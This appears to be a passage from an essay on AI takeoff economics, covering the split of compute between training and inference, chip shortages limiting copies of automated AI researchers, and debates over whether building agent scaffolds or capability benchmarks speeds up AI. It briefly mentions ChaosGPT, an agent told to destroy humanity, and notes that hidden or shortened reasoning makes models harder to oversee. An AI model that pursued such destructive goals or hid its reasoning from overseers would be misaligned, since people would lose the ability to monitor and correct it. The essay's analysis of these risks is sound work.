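The exchange rates calculated for reasoning models are 0.66 to 0.9 orders of magnitude of inference compute for each order of magnitude of training compute. At those rates, training should get 40% to 47% of total compute, with the rest going to inference. One would get ten times as much as the other only if the exchange rate were very lopsided. Epoch AI warns that the argument for this split fails if developers have already used up the known ways to save on inference, and that developers can't predict demand perfectly.

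This gives a developer a strong reason to get rid of a large premium. A company whose automated researchers each needed 1,000 times the usual inference would be in the position of the developer with 1 unit of training and 100 of inference, and could save most of its costs by training a better model. Ord's figures show that the strength of this incentive depends on the amount of use. For a single question, a developer could use trillions of tokens before the bill became noticeable next to the cost of training. When most compute already goes to inference, using ten times as much inference per answer raises the total cost nearly tenfold, while using ten times as much training raises it only about threefold. Costly scaffolds therefore suit rare, valuable tasks, and developers will want to make inference cheaper for automated researchers that work around the clock.

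Developers also overtrain small models to make heavy use cheaper. Ruiloba Portilla compared models' sizes with the Chinchilla-optimal size for their training compute and found that the ratio had fallen to 0.58 of its previous value each year, halving about every 15 months. This can't continue indefinitely. He cites one estimate that models stop being workable below about 30% of the optimal size, and other work finding that models below a critical size never learn rare and complex tasks, because common tasks take up all their capacity. The 30% limit can't be firm, since Beam, with 1,000 tokens per active parameter, has only about 14% of the optimal number of active parameters. But Beam also has many parameters that are inactive on any given token. The problem with rare tasks may matter more for research, which consists largely of work that nobody has done before.

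If training and inference use similar amounts of compute at the same time, adding the inference chips to the training cluster only about doubles the number of copies. A developer could also rent more chips. OpenAI and Anthropic already rent most of the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about a seventh of the world's working AI chips. If it had rented all the rest, it could have run about seven times as many copies, offsetting less than one OOM of a three-OOM premium.

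The quickest way for a developer to get more chips for its automated researchers is to reassign the ones that serve its customers. Dean expects a leading company to run its automated researchers on just 6% of its compute in 2027, so giving them all of it would allow about 17 times as many. The company could make much of this change within days, even if inference got no cheaper.

### The effect of a chip shortage

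With demand for tokens outgrowing supply, a shortage of chips puts a ceiling on the number of copies. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens a second the world's stock of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, about 40% of all AI computing power, could generate with Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. The answer depended heavily on how much text the model had to keep in view:

| Text in view per request | Output tokens per second |
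|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

Long requests tie up the chips' memory, and agents that work for hours have long histories. An AI working as a researcher would usually be near the bottom of the table, where the same chips support a fortieth as much output as at the top. If each stream runs at 50 tokens a second, 500 million tokens a second is 10 million streams for the whole world. The estimate of tokens from 3D/T leaves out memory use, so it is too high for agents.

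A more recent Epoch AI estimate covers how many agents could run at once on the memory that manufacturers will have shipped by the end of 2027. That memory could support 33 to 171 million agents using leading models, or billions using efficient open ones. If a developer had a tenth of the memory and gave a tenth of its share to research, it could run 330,000 to 1.7 million agents on leading models. If each agent needed 1,000 times as much memory, the developer could run only 330 to 1,700, and if each needed 40 times as much, it could run 8,000 to 43,000.

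In a shortage, prices for the largest models rise and ordinary users move to smaller ones. Anthropic has already cut what its customers can use at peak hours. A shortage slows the spread of an expensive capability to outsiders, but it restrains the developer much less, because the developer decides who gets its chips. If a company expected automated research to be worth more than sales, it could shift chips from customers to research. A shortage also gives developers more reason to work on cheaper inference.

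### How long copies would stay few

The period in which costly inference slows takeoff can end long before the premium is gone. At a 1,000-fold premium, a tenth of OpenAI's 2025 fleet could run 700 AI researchers. Ten times as many would match the human staff of a leading developer, and research would then speed up considerably. The number of copies grows as each gets cheaper and as the developer spends more. The table assumes that spending triples every year, as OpenAI's has.

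| Yearly fall in cost | 1,000-fold premium lasts, at constant spending | Growth in copies, with rising spending | Time from 700 copies to 7,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 13.5 years | 5-fold a year | 17 months |
| 5-fold | 4.3 years | 15-fold a year | 10 months |
| 10-fold | 3 years | 30-fold a year | 8 months |
| 50-fold | 1.8 years | 150-fold a year | 6 months |
| 73-fold | 1.6 years | 219-fold a year | 5 months |

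The middle rows are the most plausible, because the 1.7-fold rate leaves out savings in the number of tokens and the highest rates depend on a few expensive early models. Multiplying only the 3.2-fold gain from algorithms by the 3.4-fold yearly growth in the world's inference capacity gives 11-fold growth in copies and a period of about a year. All of these rates come from a time when people did nearly all the research. The first AIs to do research could shorten the period by making software more efficient.

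It also might not happen. The number of copies starts below 7,000 only if the scaffold makes each one more than about 100 times as expensive, and a scaffold that saves one year seems likely to make each one only 6 to 40 times as expensive. Even if the increase were more than 100-fold, a developer that feared losing a race could run 7,000 copies immediately by moving the rest of its chips from customers to research.

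## What one more researcher changes

The price of a token and the way companies divide their chips depend on the decisions of thousands of people. A programmer with a job offer from a company that builds scaffolds controls almost none of this. The programmer's choice should depend on how the world would differ if they turned the job down. It might hardly differ, even if scaffolding as a whole is very good or very bad for safety.

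The growth rates from earlier sections give a rough idea of the size. If a field has n researchers and one more joins, research effort rises by a fraction 1/n. Cunningham and colleagues assume that 1% more effort eventually makes software 1% more efficient. If effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, the newcomer brings later milestones forward by

time gained in years = ln(1 + 1/n) ÷ ln 13.5

| Researchers already in the field | Effect of one more |
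|---|---|
| 100 | 1.4 days |
| 1,000 | 3.4 hours |
| 10,000 | 20 minutes |

Even these figures are on the high side, because they are based on the newcomer's share of the field staying constant. If research effort keeps tripling every year, that share falls to a ninth within two years, and the 20 minutes become about two.

The benefits shrink along with the harm. Christiano guesses that half the time comes back later and is worth twice as much. If so, a programmer in a field of 10,000 trades 20 minutes now for ten minutes later that are twice as valuable. That trade may be slightly good or slightly bad, but what else the programmer could do matters much more. In a safety field of 100 people, the same person would add 1% to the work.

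This reasoning is useful to one person choosing a job but not to a government choosing a policy. Ten thousand people can each correctly conclude that they change almost nothing, even though together they make up the whole field.

### Work that would have happened anyway

One commenter on Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* thought the first question about any piece of work was whether somebody would have done it anyway. The example was ChaosGPT, an agent that a user built from AutoGPT and told to destroy humanity. If people were going to build such an agent soon, then testing something similar first, carefully and in a controlled setting, was clearly an improvement, even if Christiano was wrong about everything else. Building a better ChaosGPT that nobody would otherwise have tried, or building it much sooner, was probably a bad idea. Christiano's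 other arguments matter only for that second kind of work.

The commenter admitted that nobody knows what others will try. The test also becomes unreliable when developers watch one another. If every large company builds a dangerous system because it expects the others to, each can truthfully say that it changed nothing, even though they might all have held back together. The commenter didn't think this problem applied to ChaosGPT, which somebody was going to build whatever the large companies did. The problem applies much better to the race between those companies today.

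Christiano expected capability researchers to find the same improvements to agents anyway, based on the history of chain of thought. People outside OpenAI discovered it independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release, and OpenAI's staff had discussed it before training the model. AutoGPT and LangChain, a toolkit for connecting models to other software, also had several independent counterparts, and both became popular before they worked well. He expected general inventions like these to matter less in the end than the dull work of fitting agents to particular industries.

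He also had a more general reason for doubting that one contribution could matter much. AI progress depends on many things, including chips, money, trained engineers, customers and the quality of ideas, so most of them can't each have a giant effect. People with the most extreme worries about speeding up AI seemed to him to attribute effects to different causes that added up to far more than 100% of the variation in its pace.

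Another commenter argued that if agents are the easiest route to powerful AI, developers will take that route by default, without encouragement. Extra work on agents would then help only if a less safe route were about equally easy, so that the work could change which one developers took. Christiano replied that even a small shift towards better agents and smaller models would make the world safer, but he did not address whether one person can cause that shift.

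Riché's argument has the same problem, since he conceded that software research might already be too crowded for a few more people to make a difference. If so, his model is more useful as a forecast of what the industry will do than as a reason to join it.

### When a few people change the pace

Researchers' individual effects vary widely around the average. Most would leave the date of powerful AI almost unchanged, but a few might move it by months because they try something that nobody else is trying.

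Critics of Christiano's argument worry most about the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and a developer trains the model to produce answers they would rate highly. Christiano helped develop RLHF, and one reader of his post asked whether a method that may have begun as safety research had done more harm than good. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #23: Fundamental Problems with RLHF* (2023), thought that improving RLHF counted as alignment work but also advanced capabilities, and that RLHF could create an illusion of safety because it fails when people need it most. It is impossible to know how much later companies would have adopted RLHF if a small group had not worked on it early. But once companies wanted to sell chatbots, they had an obvious reason to train models on what users liked.

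The history of chain of thought is also less reassuring than Christiano made it sound. Several people found it in 2020, but it did not become standard until about 2022. Someone who demonstrated it convincingly in 2020 might have brought it into general use much sooner. Christiano blamed the delay on limited access to GPT-3 and the technique not yet working very well. If he was right, a better demonstration would have made little difference until the models improved.

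An early discovery normally stops mattering once somebody else would have made it, but its effect lasts longer if people have built on it or invested because of it in the meantime. Mowshowitz agreed that nobody could hold back better agents indefinitely, but he gave only modest weight to the argument about using up an overhang, because he thought that using up the available chips sooner encourages manufacturers to make more. A small group is therefore most likely to change the pace through a striking product or demonstration that attracts investment. A routine improvement to an existing coding agent is unlikely to have that effect.

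### How crowded the work is in 2026

In his overhang argument, Christiano assumed that companies were spending far less on agents than on larger models. That was plausible in 2023, when the best-known agents were hobby projects that mostly failed at their tasks.

This is no longer true of coding agents, which OpenAI and Anthropic now sell as products. Both companies' spending on compute is growing roughly three- to fourfold a year. That spending covers much more than agents, but a separate budget for agents would mean little because developers now train the same models to answer questions and to work through long tasks. The share of OpenAI's research compute used by its own coding agents grew 100-fold within six months, which is a better sign of where the effort goes.

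AI systems now do some of this work too. Anthropic's staff report that Claude makes them four times as productive. If that is right, three quarters of their output depends on Claude, and even if it only doubles their productivity, half does. AI probably helps most with work that is easy to check, such as speeding up inference, so a person who takes up that work competes with companies that can put more agents on the same problem overnight.

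Some gaps remain. Two changes nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games. An outsider could have thought of them, but a company with a commercial reason to look found them, as Christiano would have predicted. METR's general scaffolds matched Claude Code and Codex, so a small organisation can keep up with the companies' products, but this also suggests that a lot of extra work on a harness can add little.

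Crowding makes Christiano's trade worse, because less time comes back later, but it also shrinks each person's part in it. By his rule, one more programmer working on coding agents in 2026 probably does slight harm, amounting to minutes of lost time. Someone who builds an agent for an office job that few companies have tried to automate would change more. But an agent that prepares tax returns, for example, does little for AI research beyond earning money that a developer may spend on that research, so the hopes and fears about takeoff apply to it only weakly.

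### Measuring what agents can do

A grant can change more than a programmer does if it pays for work that companies have little reason to do themselves. In November 2023 the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited researchers to apply for grants to measure what language models could do. Experts disagreed about whether such systems would outperform professionals at nearly everything within decades or soon reach their limits, and the foundation wanted to build scientific understanding of the subject (Cotra 2023, *Two New Requests for Proposals*). One call was for benchmarks that test agents. The foundation said that almost no existing benchmark measured progress towards the most extreme capabilities, although many experts thought agents might have them within years.

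Christiano had defended this kind of work that summer. His "wild guess" was that sharing information about capabilities did 5 to 10 times as much good as the resulting acceleration did harm, even without any special advantage for agents. People who build language models already have a good sense of what the models can do, so published measurements mostly inform people outside the field. He thought a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent, though he found this hard to quantify. One commenter doubted his claim that better agents were good for safety but agreed with this part and thought it justified a lot of sharing.

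Measuring agents without also improving them is difficult. A benchmark shows what a model can do only if somebody has built an agent that uses the model well. Mowshowitz complained that ARC Evals' 2023 report on agents contained too little detail to judge whether its agents did so, and that some of the failures it described, such as an agent stuck in a loop, looked easy to fix. The foundation excluded projects to build more capable agents, but expected applicants to spend some effort on a good agent for their tests. A commenter on Christiano's post feared that companies would compete for the best score, and suggested publishing only the highest score on each task without naming the model. ARC Evals had done something similar by reporting how many agents completed each task.

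### The Open Philanthropy survey

Before launching the calls, Ajeya Cotra, who led the work at Open Philanthropy, asked other people concerned about AI risk whether she should, because she was worried about the unilateralist's curse. If ten foundations can each fund a project and nine think it harmful, the tenth can still go ahead, so the most optimistic foundation decides the outcome. Christiano had already written that small groups shouldn't act against a consensus about risk. He believed that most AI safety researchers supported sharing information about capabilities, and said that majority opposition in a relevant community would make him more sceptical.

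In *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs*, Cotra (2023) reports emailing 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time on reducing existential risk from AI for several years. She tried to include academics, company staff, policy researchers and people from MIRI. She told them she expected the work funded through these requests for proposals (RFPs) to bring superhuman AI sooner. She thought the benefits outweighed this because the results could convince people that little time was left, if that was true, and would let developers or governments tie precautions to what AI could do.

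Thirty people replied. Asked for their considered view, ignoring what else the money could do, they answered:

| Considered view of the grants | People |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Their first instincts were more divided. Sixteen liked the idea and 11 felt torn. Of the 30, 25 rated the independence of their views at 4 or 5 out of 5, so by their own account they were not mainly deferring to one another.

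Nate Soares of MIRI answered "no idea". He thought tests of capabilities might miss the real dangers and give people a false sense of security. Even if the tests worked, he saw no workable plan for responding when they found something dangerous. He expected developers either to train away the warning signs and carry on, or to realise they were in deep trouble and slow down drastically. He would rather people worked immediately on hard limits to the capabilities of current AI and on alternative ways of building it. Tests could help to set and enforce such limits, but he didn't expect people to use them that way.

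Oliver Habryka leaned positive on the grants, depending on how much research into more capable agents they would pay for. He thought a $5 million training run in many different game environments would be bad, but that smaller projects to adapt existing models, costing less than about $1 million, were probably good on balance. He had made the same distinction between learning what agents can do and training them end to end in his argument with Christiano a few weeks earlier. He was more confident that slowing AI down was good in general.

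Daniel Kokotajlo was positive, but thought there was about a 50% chance that Cotra had something better to do with her time. His reply points to the survey's main limitation for anyone deciding what to work on. Cotra set aside other uses of the money, so she asked only whether the grants would do more good than harm, not whether they would do much good compared with the alternatives.

A critic objected that an independent party should have run the survey. Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field, she knew who had given which answer, and her email began by saying what she wanted to do. She is also married to Christiano, a respondent, so she barred ARC Evals from applying. These are good reasons to discount the respondents' enthusiasm. The conclusion that most of the people asked did not oppose the grants is more reliable, because even if all 17 who didn't reply had been against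 them, 18 of the 47 would have been opposed. Cotra did not ask about building better scaffolds, so the result doesn't extend to that work.

Soares's objection is somewhat weaker now that the EU's AI Office can act on a model's capabilities, because test results can have legal consequences. But a developer that finds something dangerous in a model it uses privately still largely decides for itself how to respond.

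### Four kinds of work

The effects below are for a whole field doing more of each kind of work. One more researcher would usually have a very small effect in the same direction. "Uncertain" marks effects whose direction or size depends on a disputed point.

| Work | Date of powerful AI | Number of copies | Ease of oversight | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper training | Sooner | More, or no change (uncertain) | Harder (uncertain) | More developers can reach a given capability, but each copy becomes cheaper to run only if the saving comes from a smaller model. |
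| Cheaper inference | Sooner | More | Harder (uncertain) | The same chips run more copies and leave more compute for research, and some of the savings come from shorter or hidden reasoning. |
| Scaffolds that spend more inference | Sooner | Fewer at first (uncertain) | Easier (uncertain) | Each copy costs more until prices fall, and people can follow its steps only while the model still writes out what matters. |
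| Measuring what agents can do | Slightly sooner (uncertain) | Little direct effect | Easier (uncertain) | Results can attract investment and help developers improve agents, but they also show where precautions are needed, if anyone acts on them. |
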